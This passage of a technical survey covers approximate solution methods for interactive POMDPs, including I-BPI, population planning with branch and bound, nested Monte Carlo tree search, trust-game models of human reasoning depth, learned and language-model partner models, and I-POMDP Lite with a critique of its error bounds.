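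I-BPI's reward of 12.09 on the money-laundering problem is an average over random starting beliefs. Sonu compares it with the reward of about −450 that Ng and colleagues obtained using the particle filter, and incorrectly describes the starting beliefs as identical. In a separate test from the starting belief that Ng and colleagues used, I-BPI averaged −6.43, which is still far better.

On the larger drone problem, local optima left I-BPI's original controller far from the best one available. Sonu wrote a second version of I-BPI that focuses on improving the controller for a known starting belief. Over five realistic starting beliefs, it raised the level-1 reward from −38.37 to 26.72, but took 12,734 seconds instead of 5,695.

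I-BPI relieves all three curses to some extent. The number of nodes limits the number of models of $j$ and the size of $i$'s plan, and each further level adds one more controller. The method depends on small controllers being able to represent good behaviour, and its search may not find them. Uncertainty about $j$'s frame weakens the benefit, because each frame needs its own controller. On the smaller drone grid, a level-1 solution took 806 seconds with one frame, 2,285 with two and 4,174 with three.

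### Large populations

Extra agents are harder for I-BPI to handle, because the planner still has to track every combination of their nodes. Sonu's experiments went up to five agents in total.

In *Individual Planning in Agent Populations*, Sonu, Chen and Doshi (2015) handle many more agents by counting how many take each action, as in the earlier example of police sending two troops to three protest sites. The property that allows this is called anonymity. Peaceful and disruptive protesters have different frames, so the planner keeps a separate count for each frame.

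The planner can also ignore actions that make no difference. The intensity of the protest at one site depends on who goes there, not on movements between the other two sites. If both troops are at the site, they can calm any protest, and the number of protesters no longer matters. This property is called context-specific independence.

Together, these properties make the calculation manageable. For one site, the planner needs to know only how many peaceful and how many disruptive protesters go there, which gives at most 501,501 combinations for a crowd of 1,000.

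The program finds the probability of each combination of counts by adding protesters one at a time, starting with both counts at zero. For each protester, it predicts from that protester's models the chance that they go to the site, then splits the probability of every existing combination between "one more" and "no change". It never lists the joint actions, and the work grows polynomially with the number of protesters.

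The belief about the protesters must also be compact. Sonu and colleagues assume that the protesters' models are independent of each other once the physical state is known. With 27 physical states and five nodes per protester, a belief about 1,000 protesters then takes about 135,000 numbers instead of $27 \times 5^{1000}$. The assumption still allows for correlation between agents reacting to the same current state, but not for correlation from a shared past, for example between two agents who both heard the tiger before it moved.

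Sonu and colleagues planned three steps ahead for more than 1,000 protesters in 4.5 hours, and four steps ahead in about 7 hours, on a 2.8 GHz machine with 4 GB of memory. They had to sample observations, because counting does not reduce the curse of history.

In the thesis, Sonu replaced sampling with branch and bound, an exact method. For each action, the program calculates an optimistic value by assuming the most favourable counts of protesters, and a pessimistic value by assuming the least favourable ones. If one action's optimistic value is below another's pessimistic value, the program discards the first action and every plan that begins with it. Both calculations use only the 27 physical states, so they take little time even with a large crowd.

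| Protesters | Steps | All plans | Branch and bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 193 s | 10 s |
| 100 | 4 | 3,651 s | 44 s |
| 100 | 5 | over 6 hours | 187 s |
| 1,000 | 3 | 6,782 s | 465 s |
| 1,000 | 4 | over 6 hours | 2,135 s |
| 2,000 | 3 | over 6 hours | 4,189 s |

With 100 protesters, each step added to the horizon multiplied the branch-and-bound time by a little over four, whereas the full planning tree has 72 branches at each belief. Discarding actions therefore slows this growth but does not stop it. Doubling the crowd from 1,000 to 2,000 multiplied the time for a three-step horizon by nine, which is consistent with time growing roughly as the cube of the crowd size.

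The method reduces the part of the curse of dimensionality that comes from having many agents. It needs a known starting belief, and it models each protester as a level-0 agent with a small controller. It would not suit a market in which one large trader moves prices more than a hundred small traders do, unless the planner gave the large trader its own frame.

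## Tree search and learned approximations

I-PBVI and I-BPI prepare plans for many beliefs that the agent may never hold. An agent that can compute between moves only needs to choose its next action for its current belief. Monte Carlo tree search chooses that action by simulating possible futures at random, running most of its simulations on actions that have done well in earlier ones.

### Searching from one belief

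The standard version for POMDPs is partially observable Monte Carlo planning (POMCP), which David Silver and Joel Veness introduced in 2010. It needs only a simulator, a program that takes a state and an action and returns a random next state, observation and reward. The search tree has a node for each history of actions and observations that the simulations have reached. Each simulation has four stages:

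1. Draw a state from the current belief.
2. As long as the history is already in the tree, choose the action with the highest score and simulate one step.
3. At the first new history, add a node and finish the simulation with a simple rule, such as random actions. This "rollout" gives a rough first estimate of the node's value.
4. Use the total reward to update the average for every action taken along the way.

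The score of action $a$ at history $h$ is

$$\bar V(h,a) + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(h)}{N(h,a)}}$$

where $\bar V(h,a)$ is the average total reward after taking $a$, $N(h)$ is the number of visits to $h$, and $N(h,a)$ is the number of times the search has tried $a$ there. The second term is a bonus for actions that the search has seldom tried, and $c$ sets its size.

Suppose a lone agent in the tiger game has one step left and a belief of 0.5. The search has run 100 simulations, listening in 80 of them, with an average reward of −1, and opening each door in 10, with an average of −45. With $c = 110$, listening scores 25.4 and each door scores 29.6, so the next simulation opens a door. Each try shrinks that door's bonus, and the search soon returns to listening. The observation sampling that Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz used in 2009, by contrast, spends the same effort on good and bad actions.

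The search also produces the agent's next belief without applying Bayes' rule. Suppose 1,000 simulations start from an even belief and listen first. The tiger is on the left in about 500 of them, and 425 of those produce a left growl, as do 75 of the other 500. The node for "listen, left growl" collects these 500 states, and 85% of them have the tiger on the left, as Bayes' rule requires. If the agent then actually listens and hears a left growl, that node becomes the root of the next search. *Influence-Augmented Online Planning for Complex Environments* (2020) points out that the same simulations are used both to choose an action and to update the belief. *Ensuring Logic in the Fog* (2026) explains that sampling states eases the curse of dimensionality, while sampling histories eases the curse of history.

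Rare observations leave few particles. When both agents listen in the two-agent game, only about 25 of 1,000 simulations produce both a growl and a creak from the left.

### Simulating an agent that is also planning

*Monte Carlo Planning method estimates planning horizons during interactive social exchange* (Hula, Montague and Dayan, 2018; first published in 2015) adapted POMCP to I-POMDPs. Each simulation draws a model of $j$ along with the physical state. At every simulated step, the program must determine the action this $j$ would take and then update $j$'s belief. The search avoids calculating $i$'s own future beliefs, but it still requires some explicit inference for $j$, because a realistic $j$ learns during the game.

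If $j$ is at level 0, a stored POMDP solution can supply its actions. At higher levels, the obvious method is to run a separate search for $j$ each time $i$'s search simulates one of $j$'s actions. With 1,000 simulations of four steps each, $i$'s search contains 4,000 steps. If each step at level 2 or above requires a search of the same size at the level below, a level-2 planner simulates 16 million steps and a level-3 planner simulates 64 billion.

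One way to reduce this work is to postpone modelling $j$. *Bimodal Switching for Online Planning in Multiagent Settings* (Sonu and Doshi, 2013) proposes a planner that at first acts as if it were alone, using fast POMDP methods, and later switches to multi-agent planning. It suits problems in which $i$ can detect $j$'s actions only through their effect on the physical state. While $i$ is unsure of the state, its observations reveal little about $j$, so an elaborate model of $j$ would not help much.

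### The trust game

Hula, Montague and Dayan wanted to explain how people behave in a two-player game. In each of 10 rounds, an investor receives 20 units of money and sends some of it to a trustee. The experimenter triples that amount, and the trustee decides how much of it to return. If the investor sends $x$ and the trustee returns $y$, the investor ends the round with $20 - x + y$ and the trustee with $3x - y$. To limit the number of possibilities, the model gives each player five actions.

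Both players see every action, so the only thing hidden from a player is the partner's attitude to fairness. The model represents this attitude with a "guilt" parameter $\alpha$. A player subtracts $\alpha$ times any advantage over the partner from its own payoff. If the investor sends all 20 units, the trustee holds 60. Keeping everything is then worth 60 to a "greedy" trustee ($\alpha = 0$), 36 to a "pragmatic" one ($\alpha = 0.4$) and nothing to a "guilty" one ($\alpha = 1$). Returning half is worth 30 to all three. If they considered only that round, the greedy and pragmatic trustees would therefore keep the money and the guilty one would share it.

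The modelled players choose each action with probability proportional to $e^{\beta Q}$, where $Q$ is the action's expected value and $\beta$ is 1/3, so they are about 2.7 times as likely to choose an action worth 3 units more than another. This avoids the unrealistic assumption that $j$ always chooses the best action.

The program updates beliefs about the partner's guilt with an approximate rule. Each type starts with a count of 1, and after each action the program adds to that count the probability that the type would have taken the action. If a return has probability 0.6 for a guilty trustee, 0.3 for a pragmatic one and 0.1 for a greedy one, the investor's belief that the trustee is guilty rises from 0.33 to 0.40. Bayes' rule for a partner of fixed type would raise it to 0.60. The modelled players therefore learn slowly, which probably makes them easier to deceive.

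Hula and colleagues number the levels from −1, so their level-0 player already learns about its partner and corresponds to level 1 in Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's scheme. They also prove that some levels are redundant in this game. A level-0 trustee expects an investor who does not respond to its returns, so it gains nothing from planning ahead. A level-1 investor who models that trustee therefore behaves like a level-0 investor. This leaves levels 0 and 2 for the investor and levels 0 and 1 for the trustee.

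Each player also has a planning horizon of 0, 2 or 7 further rounds. A round can end in 21 ways, so looking two rounds beyond the current one involves up to 9,261 sequences, and looking seven beyond it involves about 38 billion. Earlier studies of the game had stopped at a horizon of two. With 25,000 simulations, the tree search estimated the probabilities of the first action to within about 0.1 of their final values, even for a horizon of nine, in less than two minutes on a 2.2 GHz Xeon core. At a horizon of two, with 10,000 simulations, it was 200 times as fast as the earlier grid calculation.

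Longer horizons made deception possible. A pragmatic level-1 trustee can begin by returning more than a fair share, which persuades the investor to send more, and later start keeping the money. The table shows the results of simulated games between such a trustee and a guilty investor.

| Investor's level | Investor's horizon | Trustee's horizon | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 7 | The investor trusts the trustee until near the end |
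| 2 | 7 | 7 | The investor cuts its offers soon after the trustee turns greedy |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | The trustee turns greedy too early and builds less trust |
| 2 | 2 | 7 | The trustee exploits the investor for almost the whole game |

In the last row, the investor reasons more deeply than the trustee but still loses out because it doesn't look far enough ahead. This bears on how a planner should divide its computing time between depth of reasoning and looking ahead.

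### Estimating people's planning horizons

The same program can also estimate level, guilt and horizon from a recorded game. It calculates how likely the observed choices are for each combination of the three and picks the most likely combination. On simulated games, it recovered guilt very reliably. Its worst errors were for investors with a horizon of 7 who faced trustees with a horizon of 2. It often estimated these investors' horizon as 2, because planning further ahead brings no advantage against a short-sighted trustee.

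Hula and colleagues then analysed 195 real pairs in which every investor was a healthy volunteer. There were four groups of trustees: people with borderline personality disorder, which often makes relationships unstable; healthy people of similar socioeconomic status; healthy volunteers who were anonymous; and healthy volunteers who had briefly met the investor. Investors had significantly shorter estimated horizons with the first two groups than with the anonymous volunteers. The difference was not significant for investors who had met their trustee.

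These estimates may not show that the investors planned less. Erratic trustees could have produced the same confusion as in the simulated games, and Hula and colleagues accept that both explanations are possible. The model's fit was also modest: it gave people's choices a geometric mean probability of about 0.31, compared with 0.20 for random guessing among five actions.

The players in the model infer only each other's guilt. Each player assumes that the partner has the same planning horizon and reasons exactly one level lower. Inferring the horizon and level as well would have required much more computation.

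### Storing the lower levels

*A Model of Risk and Mental State Shifts during Social Interaction* (Hula, Vilares and colleagues, 2017) replaced the random simulations with an exact calculation. The program computes the lower levels first and stores the results. When a level-4 investor needs the level-3 trustee's response to some history, the program looks up that response, which was itself computed from the stored results for level 2. Each further level adds another set of results, so the work grows linearly with the level instead of exponentially.

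A 10-round game between a level-4 investor and a level-3 trustee took less than two minutes and 0.8 GB of memory. The planning horizon was limited to four steps, but this mattered little because players with horizons of 4 and 7 behaved similarly in this game. If memory grows with the number of histories, a fifth step would need about 21 times as much memory, roughly 17 GB. So storing the lower levels eases the curse of nested reasoning but not the curse of history.

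The trust game suits this method because both players see every action, so $i$ always knows which history $j$ has seen and can look up a single response. In the tiger game, $i$ does not know what $j$ heard, so it would have to look up a response for every history that $j$ might have observed and weight the results.

The 2017 study also changed the model of the players. The original model overestimated the amounts investors sent to trustees with borderline personality disorder by about 40%. It also missed sudden breakdowns in which an investor sent nothing in the round after a poor return. Hula and colleagues added a state of irritation to the model. A partner's disappointing action can irritate a player, who may then stop cooperating and reason less deeply. One player's action can therefore change how the other makes decisions, which Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's non-manipulability assumption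 rules out. Adding irritation and a parameter for risk aversion made the model fit people's choices much more closely.

### One tree for each level

In 2022, Jonathon Schwartz, Ruijia Zhou and Hanna Kurniawati developed a more general nested search, Interactive Nested Tree Monte-Carlo Planning (I-NTMCP). Schwartz (2023), in *Towards Scalable and Robust Decision Making in Partially Observable, Multi-Agent Systems*, describes it as a sequence of linked trees, one for each level of reasoning. A level-2 planner has a tree for itself, one for a level-1 $j$ and one for a level-0 $i$. Each tree holds an approximately optimal policy for an agent at its level and provides the predictions that the tree above needs. I-NTMCP does not start a new search for $j$ at every simulated step, and it expands $j$'s tree mainly where it matters for $i$'s current belief.

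In *i-ntmcp*, the program's public code, Schwartz lists two kinds of test problem: a runner and a chaser on grids of three sizes, and a pursuit-evasion game. I-NTMCP found substantially better policies than I-POMDP Lite, a fast solver from 2013 that assumes $j$ can see the physical state, and was in the best case more than 50 times as fast. It also planned effectively in a problem with over 88,000 states and at much deeper levels than earlier solvers had reached.

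Nested tree search eases the curses of dimensionality and history when planning from the current belief, because the user sets the number of simulations and the program creates a model of $j$ only when a simulation reaches it. It also eases the curse of nested reasoning, since each additional level adds one tree instead of multiplying the searches.

All three curses can return as sampling error. In the tiger game, $j$ has $18^3 = 5{,}832$ possible histories over three steps. If 10,000 simulations were spread evenly, each history would get fewer than two visits on average, and the prediction of $j$'s action after each one would be little better than a guess. Real searches concentrate on likely histories, so their predictions are worst for unlikely ones. An error in a lower tree also distorts the trees above it, and running more simulations in the top tree alone cannot correct that error.

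*Online Competitive Information Gathering for Partially Observable Trajectory Games* objects that researchers had tested particle filters and tree search for I-POMDPs only on simple games with discrete states. I-NTMCP also assumes that $j$ reasons at one particular level, so it cannot detect when $j$ reasons more or less deeply than that.

Tree search can handle more agents if the planner models only some of them. *Scalable Decision-Theoretic Planning in Open and Typed Multiagent Systems* (2019) deals with groups that agents can join and leave, such as firefighting robots that run out of supplies. Earlier planners for such groups handled up to five agents. The new method models a few of the other agents in detail and extrapolates their behaviour to the rest.

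### Replacing nested models with a list of policies

*Combining a Meta-Policy and Monte-Carlo Planning for Scalable Type-Based Reasoning* (2023) presents POTMMCP, the successor to I-NTMCP, and drops nesting. Instead, $i$ has a belief over a fixed list of policies that $j$ might follow. Each policy specifies $j$'s behaviour completely, so predicting $j$'s actions doesn't require solving a planning problem. A policy may respond to what $i$ does, but the planner doesn't explicitly model what $j$ believes.

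POTMMCP also uses the listed policies to guide $i$'s own search. A "meta-policy" chooses among them according to which policies $i$ thinks the others are following, so the search starts from sensible actions instead of random ones. The largest test had four agents, about $10^{14}$ states and $10^8$ observations. Schwartz says in *Towards Scalable Planning in Partially Observable, Multi-Agent Environments* that the method converges to the optimal solution if the models of the other agents are accurate. That condition is as demanding as I-PBVI's requirement that $j$'s true model be on the list.

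A program can also revise its list of models during the interaction. In *Incorporating Inference into Online Planning in Multiagent Settings*, Chen, Doshi and colleagues keep a small set of models and update it using data on how the other agent behaves. They prove a bound on the resulting error that holds with a stated probability.

### Learning frames and dynamics

Most of the planners above must be given $j$'s preferences and a model of the environment. In 2018, Han and Gmytrasiewicz removed part of this requirement by including in each particle a hypothesis about $j$'s frame as well as $j$'s belief. Suppose $i$ thinks $j$'s penalty for meeting the tiger is equally likely to be 10 or 100, and knows that $j$ plans one step ahead and has no idea where the tiger is. As in the earlier example, $j$ opens a door only if the penalty is 10. If $i$ listens and hears a creak from either side, the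 probability $i$ assigns to the lower penalty rises from 0.5 to 0.90.

Frames do not change, so resampling can copy the hypotheses in the initial particles but cannot create better ones. A filter that estimates fixed quantities therefore needs a way to vary its samples, or it may settle on a poor hypothesis. Han and Gmytrasiewicz tested their method on the tiger game and a drone problem. A reviewer found the results rather inconclusive and noted the lack of standard baselines.

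The Bayes-adaptive I-POMDP, which Ng and colleagues proposed in 2012, lets $i$ learn the transition and observation probabilities by adding counts of past events to the interactive state. If $i$ has counted five correct growls and three false ones, it estimates their accuracy at 0.625. But $i$ never sees the tiger while it listens, so it does not know which count to increase after a growl. A left growl is counted as correct in particles with the tiger on the left and as false in the others, so the counts come to differ between particles. Adding the counts to the state also makes the curse of dimensionality worse.

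### Neural networks in place of inference

In 2019 Han and Gmytrasiewicz built an I-POMDP into a neural network, IPOMDP-net. The network has layers for updating beliefs and for planning, and training by trial and error adjusts the probabilities and rewards inside it. Its planning method, QMDP, assumes that all uncertainty will disappear after the next action, so it assigns no value to gathering information. In a grid example from *Single-Agent Planning in a Multi-Agent System* (2025), a planner that considered its future beliefs needed 5 steps, a QMDP planner needed 6, and planners that ignored uncertainty when planning needed 7.

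*Neural Amortized Inference for Nested Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2024), by Kunal Jha and colleagues, replaces only the inner inference with a trained network, which directly estimates what the lower levels would infer. This avoids most of the nested computation at each decision, with little loss of accuracy in two test domains.

The computation moves into training, which has to cover the situations and partners the agent will meet. A trained network also lacks the particle filter's guarantee that its belief converges on the exact one as the number of particles grows. If the network learned the wrong response, extra computing time at the moment of decision does not correct it. In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025) count the 2024 method among neural approaches that remain brittle in unfamiliar situations.

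*NestRL* trains agents one level at a time. The designers write several fixed level-0 policies, and a set of level-1 agents learns to work with them. Those agents are then frozen, and a level-2 agent learns to work with all of them. A network that summarises the interaction so far replaces the interactive belief. *NestRL* tests this method on a version of the cooking game Overcooked in which two players must settle on one of three recipes without talking.

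The table shows how often teams succeeded when the agent was paired with an adaptive partner it had not trained with. The original regime trained agents only with level-0 partners.

| Agent design | Original training | Nested training |
|---|---|---|
| PACE | 56% | 83% |
| Generalist | 53% | 87% |
| LIAM | 50% | 70% |
| LIAMx | 35% | 92% |
| LILI | 44% | 68% |
| NestRL | 63% | 82% |

All six designs improved, so the benefit comes mainly from the order of training and not from NestRL's own network. Agents that trained together without levels succeeded every time with their training partners but only 19% of the time with new ones. In a study with 25 people, teams with NestRL delivered the dish in 79.6% of episodes, compared with 52.0% for PACE.

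*NestRL* proves that nested training prevents agents from developing signals that only their training partners understand. The proof assumes that a single policy can do as well with every partner as the best policy for that partner, which is realistic only if the agent loses nothing while it finds out which partner it has. The agents in the tests share a reward, and *NestRL* leaves partly conflicting goals to later work.

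*ToMCAT* (2025) combines two networks within the I-POMDP framework. One uses teammates' past behaviour to predict what they will do. The other is a diffusion model, which refines random noise into a possible course of action for the whole team, consistent with those predictions. The framework allows for self-interested agents, and the "model of $j$" can be any representation of $j$'s private information.

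### Programs written by a language model

Jha, Huang and colleagues use a language model to write the models of $j$. Their method, ROTE, gives the language model a record of $j$'s behaviour and prompts it for many short Python programs that could explain that behaviour. ROTE then weights the programs by Bayes' rule and can replace unlikely ones with new attempts. This gives it a way to find a few plausible candidates among billions, which inference over finite-state machines lacked.

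Each program predicts one action. ROTE gives that action probability $1-\varepsilon$ and divides the remaining $\varepsilon$ equally among the others. With six actions and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, each time one program predicts correctly and another does not, the odds in favour of the first are multiplied by 45. If two programs were equally likely at first, the one with three more correct predictions becomes about 91,000 times as likely as the other.

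In a grid world where agents patrol or move coloured blocks, ROTE predicted people's next actions about as accurately as other people did. It was up to 50% more accurate than the alternatives, including a method that infers beliefs and goals. People were still much better at predicting some purposeful behaviour, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner. ROTE used a small language model with 16 billion parameters, and Jha and colleagues suggest that stronger models may close this gap.

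ROTE's first prediction is slow because it has to write the programs, but later predictions only require running them. That would suit tree search, where $i$ has to predict $j$'s actions thousands of times. However, ROTE does no planning, and its tests measured only how well it predicts actions. A planner would also need to know how $j$ will respond to moves $i$ has never made, and programs that fit $j$'s past behaviour equally well may predict different responses.

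## I-POMDP Lite: predicting the other agent as if it saw everything

Particle filters, point-based planning and tree search all approximate the solution of an I-POMDP. In 2013, Hoang and Low instead simplified the problem. Their model, I-POMDP Lite, assumes that agent $j$ can see the physical state, although the planner, $i$, cannot. Agent $i$ then doesn't have to reason about $j$'s uncertainty about the world, which makes $j$'s actions much easier to predict.

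Hoang and Low (2012) presented an earlier version of this idea in *Intention-Aware Planning under Uncertainty for Interacting with Self-Interested, Boundedly Rational Agents*. They recommend assuming that $j$ sees everything when $j$ has better senses than $i$, or when $i$ does not know how good $j$'s senses are and does not want to underestimate a competitor. They concede that the simplified model is less expressive than an I-POMDP.

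### The nested MDP

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a planning problem in which the agent sees the state. An MDP is far easier to solve than a POMDP because the solver computes one value for each state instead of one for each belief. Hoang and Low's nested MDP extends the MDP to two agents that both see the state and reason about each other.

At level 0, $i$ assumes that $j$ chooses its actions at random. At level $k$, $i$ assumes that $j$ reasons at one of the lower levels, with probability $p(l)$ for level $l$, an idea that comes from the cognitive hierarchy model of games. Without better information, $i$ considers all the lower levels equally likely. The predicted probability of $j$'s action is

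$$\hat\pi_j^k(s,a_j) = \begin{cases} 1/|A_j| & \text{if } k = 0 \\ \sum_{l=0}^{k-1} p(l)\, \pi_j^l(s,a_j) & \text{if } k > 0 \end{cases}$$

where $\pi_j^l$ is $j$'s best policy at level $l$, with ties split evenly. With $h+1$ steps to go, the value of a state to $i$ is

$$U_i^{k,h+1}(s) = \max_{a_i} \sum_{a_j} \hat\pi_j^k(s,a_j) \Big[ R_i(s,a_i,a_j) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,a_i,a_j,s')\, U_i^{k,h}(s') \Big]$$

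Suppose two drivers reach a junction together and each can go or wait. A driver loses 1 point by waiting and 100 points in a crash. A level-0 driver expects the other to go half the time, so going would lose 50 points on average, and the driver waits. A level-1 driver expects to meet a level-0 driver, who would wait, and therefore goes. A level-2 driver thinks the other is equally likely to be level 0 or level 1, so going would carry a 0.5 chance of a crash, and the driver waits. Two level-1 drivers would crash, because each is certain that the other will wait.

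To solve $i$'s level-3 problem, the program first solves $j$'s problem at levels 0, 1 and 2 and $i$'s at levels 0 and 1. Including the level-3 problem, that makes six MDPs, or $2k$ for a level-$k$ problem. An I-POMDP planner with 50 models at each level had to solve 125,000 POMDPs at the bottom level alone. I-POMDP Lite avoids this multiplication because $j$ has only one model at each level, with no belief that could take many values. For a horizon of $h$ steps, the total time is proportional to $kh|S|^2$.

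### From predictions to a plan

I-POMDP Lite uses these predictions inside a POMDP. The program solves $j$'s nested MDPs first and stores $\Pr(a_j \mid s) = \hat\pi_j^k(s,a_j)$ for every state. Agent $i$ then plans with the equations

$$V_{n+1}(b) = \max_{a_i} \Big[ \sum_{s,a_j} b(s) \Pr(a_j \mid s) R_i(s,a_i,a_j) + \gamma \sum_{a_j,o_i} \Pr(a_j,o_i \mid b,a_i)\, V_n(b') \Big]$$

$$b'(s') = \beta\, O_i(s',a_i,o_i) \sum_s T(s,a_i,a_j,s') \Pr(a_j \mid s)\, b(s)$$

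The belief $b$ covers only physical states. A $j$ that sees the state is certain of it, so each physical state occurs with exactly one belief of $j$, rather than the many possible in an I-POMDP. In Hoang and Low's games, this leaves 10 states, whereas I-PBVI needed 66,110 to plan two steps ahead.

The values still form a surface made of flat pieces, so ordinary point-based value iteration works. Let $B$ be the set of beliefs for which the program plans. Hoang and Low give the total time, treating the numbers of actions and observations as constants, as

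$$O\big(h|S|(k|S| + |B|^2)\big)$$

This leaves out the part of the backup that multiplies every old vector by the transition probabilities. That step takes time proportional to $|S|^2|B|$ unless each state leads to only a few others. The corrected total is $O(h|S|(k|S| + |S||B| + |B|^2))$, which is larger than the original when there are more states than beliefs but still grows only linearly with the horizon and the level.

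| Curse | How I-POMDP Lite avoids it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Dimensionality | Each physical state has only one belief of $j$ | The cost of many physical states |
| History | The program plans only for selected beliefs of $i$ | The plan may be poor at other beliefs |
| Nested reasoning | Each level adds one MDP for each agent | A small, constant cost per level |

Point-based planning relieves the curse of history in I-POMDP Lite, as it would in any POMDP. I-POMDP Lite also avoids a problem with I-PBVI, where $j$'s possible histories reappeared as extra interactive states. Like an I-POMDP, the model is still at least as hard to solve exactly as a POMDP. Hoang and Low's claim that they solve it in polynomial time refers to the approximate solution.

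### Tests with both agents sighted

Hoang and Low first tested the nested MDP by itself, in two games where both agents see everything. In the first game, an autonomous car crosses a junction from the south while a human-driven car crosses from the west. The junction is a seven-by-seven grid. Each car can slow down, go forward, veer left or right, or go fast, and its speed can change by at most one level at a time. The cars' positions and speeds together give more than 18,000 states.

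The planner's average penalty over 800 crossings was its relative delay plus 100 times its accident rate. One accident per 100 crossings therefore counted as much as taking six actions to cross instead of the minimum three. Planners at levels 1 and 2 had lower penalties than a level-0 planner, which treats the other car as noise.

A program written by Hoang and Low drove the other car. It assumes the autonomous car acts at random, estimates how likely each of its own actions is to cause an accident in the next step, and usually picks one of the safest. This is close to the level-0 reasoning that a level-1 planner expects. As Hoang and Low also say, the result shows that the nested MDP helps when the other driver fits the model.

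The second game is simplified soccer on a four-by-five grid. The table shows how many goals, out of 10,000, each player scored against each opponent. The equilibrium player uses Nash-Q, which learns a Nash equilibrium strategy, and the hand-built opponent follows simple rules for scoring and blocking.

| Opponent | Equilibrium player | Nested MDP, level 1 | MDP, level 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 4,970 | 4,955 | 2,393 |
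| MDP, level 0 | 7,602 | 7,558 | 4,983 |
| Random | 9,771 | 9,936 | 9,770 |
| Hand-built | 5,575 | 6,069 | 2,880 |

A difference of 45 from an even split is within the range of chance, so the nested player drew with the equilibrium player. It also exploited the two weaker opponents, random and hand-built, better than the equilibrium player did, even though they did not fit its model. But the nested strategy lacks the equilibrium strategy's guarantee of limited losses against every opponent. Hoang and Low did not test it against a level-2 opponent, which would have partly predicted its moves.

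### The zero-sum games

The main experiments compare I-POMDP Lite with an I-POMDP player that uses I-PBVI. Each game has 10 physical states and three actions per player, and lasts 40 stages with a discount factor of 0.95. Both players plan at level 1 and face two level-0 opponents. One is a POMDP agent that observes the state only partially, as the I-POMDP player assumes. The other is an MDP agent that sees the state, as I-POMDP Lite assumes. The scores are averages over 1,000 games, with margins of about 1.4 to 1.8.

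| Observations | Player | Steps planned | Score against POMDP opponent | Score against MDP opponent | Planning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | I-PBVI | 2 | 13.33 | −37.88 | 177 s |
| 8 | Lite | 1 | 15.22 | 15.18 | 0.02 s |
| 8 | Lite | 3 | 17.40 | 24.23 | 0.45 s |
| 8 | Lite | 10 | 17.43 | 24.67 | 24 s |
| 10 | I-PBVI | 2 | 5.70 | −9.62 | 815 s |
| 10 | Lite | 1 | 11.18 | 20.25 | 0.03 s |
| 10 | Lite | 3 | 14.89 | 27.49 | 0.95 s |
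| 10 | Lite | 10 | 15.01 | 26.91 | 34 s |

I-PBVI ran out of memory at three steps in both games, because its state set grew at least 24-fold with the extra step.

I-POMDP Lite scored higher against the opponent that saw the state than against the one with limited senses, because the first opponent believed $i$ was acting at random and $i$ could predict its choice in every state. In a further test, the opponent saw the state with probability $p$ at each stage and otherwise played as a POMDP agent. As $p$ rose, the I-POMDP player's score fell quickly and I-POMDP Lite's lead widened.

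I-POMDP Lite also outscored the I-POMDP player against the POMDP opponent, which is more surprising because the I-POMDP player models that opponent correctly. Hoang and Low attribute this mainly to I-POMDP Lite's ability to plan further ahead, but their own figures count against this explanation. With 10 observations, I-POMDP Lite scored 11.18 when it planned one step ahead, almost twice what I-PBVI scored when it planned two. Planning 10 steps instead of three added almost nothing to I-POMDP Lite's score against the POMDP opponent.

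The I-PBVI player may have been weak. It had to choose a small number of beliefs in a space with tens of thousands of dimensions, and its list of models covered only two steps of a 40-stage game. The results therefore show that I-POMDP Lite can beat a poor approximation of an I-POMDP in these games, but not that assuming the opponent sees everything is better than modelling its beliefs well.

The advantage in speed is much clearer. In the 100-state game where I-PBVI could not finish a two-step plan in 12 hours, I-POMDP Lite planned 100 steps ahead in about six and a half hours. Hoang and Low describe the growth in planning time as linear, but in the smaller game this holds only at longer horizons. The time rose 38-fold between three and eight steps, to 17 seconds, probably because the program had fewer beliefs to process at the shortest horizons. It then rose by about 3.6 seconds per step.

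### When sight can stand in for belief

Hoang and Low give a theorem to justify predicting a POMDP agent as if it were an MDP agent. It applies to a level-0 $j$ and sets three conditions for some small number $\varepsilon$:

- $j$ assigns a probability of at least $1-\varepsilon$ to the true state;
- every pair of actions in every state leads to one particular next state with probability at least $1-\varepsilon/2$;
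- every state produces one particular observation with probability at least $1-\varepsilon/2$.

The value of an action to a $j$ with limited senses then differs from its value to a sighted $j$ by at most a constant times

$$\varepsilon\, \frac{R_{max}-R_{min}}{1-\gamma}$$

The proof works one step at a time, and its "constant" grows at each step. Adding up that growth gives a larger limit:

$$\varepsilon\, \frac{(1+\gamma)(R_{max}-R_{min})}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

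The extra factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ reflects the real risk that $j$ may not notice an unexpected change in the state and keep choosing the wrong action for many steps. An agent that sees the state would correct itself at once.

With a discount factor of 0.95, the corrected limit is $780\,\varepsilon$ times the range of rewards. The values of any two policies differ by at most 20 times that range, so the limit is informative only if $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.026. Every transition and observation must then be at least 98.7% predictable. In the games with 10 observations, the correct observation had a probability of 0.8 or more, which allows $\varepsilon$ to be as high as 0.4. The tiger game also falls far short of 98.7%, because opening a door makes the tiger equally likely to be on either side.

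The theorem also compares values, not actions. If two actions are almost equally good, a tiny difference in value can change which one $j$ prefers, so Hoang and Low only conjecture that the two kinds of agent will usually act alike.

### The cost of a wrong prediction

A second theorem limits how much reward $i$ loses when its predictions are wrong. Let $\varepsilon_p$ be the largest error in the predicted probability of any action in any state. After $n$ backups, the loss is at most

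$$2\varepsilon_p |A_j| R_{max} \Big[ \gamma^{n-1} + \frac{1}{1-\gamma} \Big( 1 + \frac{3\gamma|\Omega_i|}{1-\gamma} \Big) \Big]$$

Hoang and Low define $R_{max}$ as the largest reward, but it has to be the reward's largest absolute value. In the driving task, where every action carries a penalty, their definition would give a limit of zero or less.

For the game with three actions and eight observations, the inner bracket is $1 + 22.8/0.05 = 457$. Dividing by 0.05 and multiplying by $2 \times 3$ gives a bound of about $55{,}000\,\varepsilon_p R_{max}$. If rewards lie between $-R_{max}$ and $R_{max}$, the best and worst possible totals differ by only $40R_{max}$, so the bound is uninformative unless $\varepsilon_p$ is below about 0.0007. A level-1 planner usually assigns probability 1 to one action and 0 to the others, so one wrong prediction in one state can make $\varepsilon_p$ equal to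 1.

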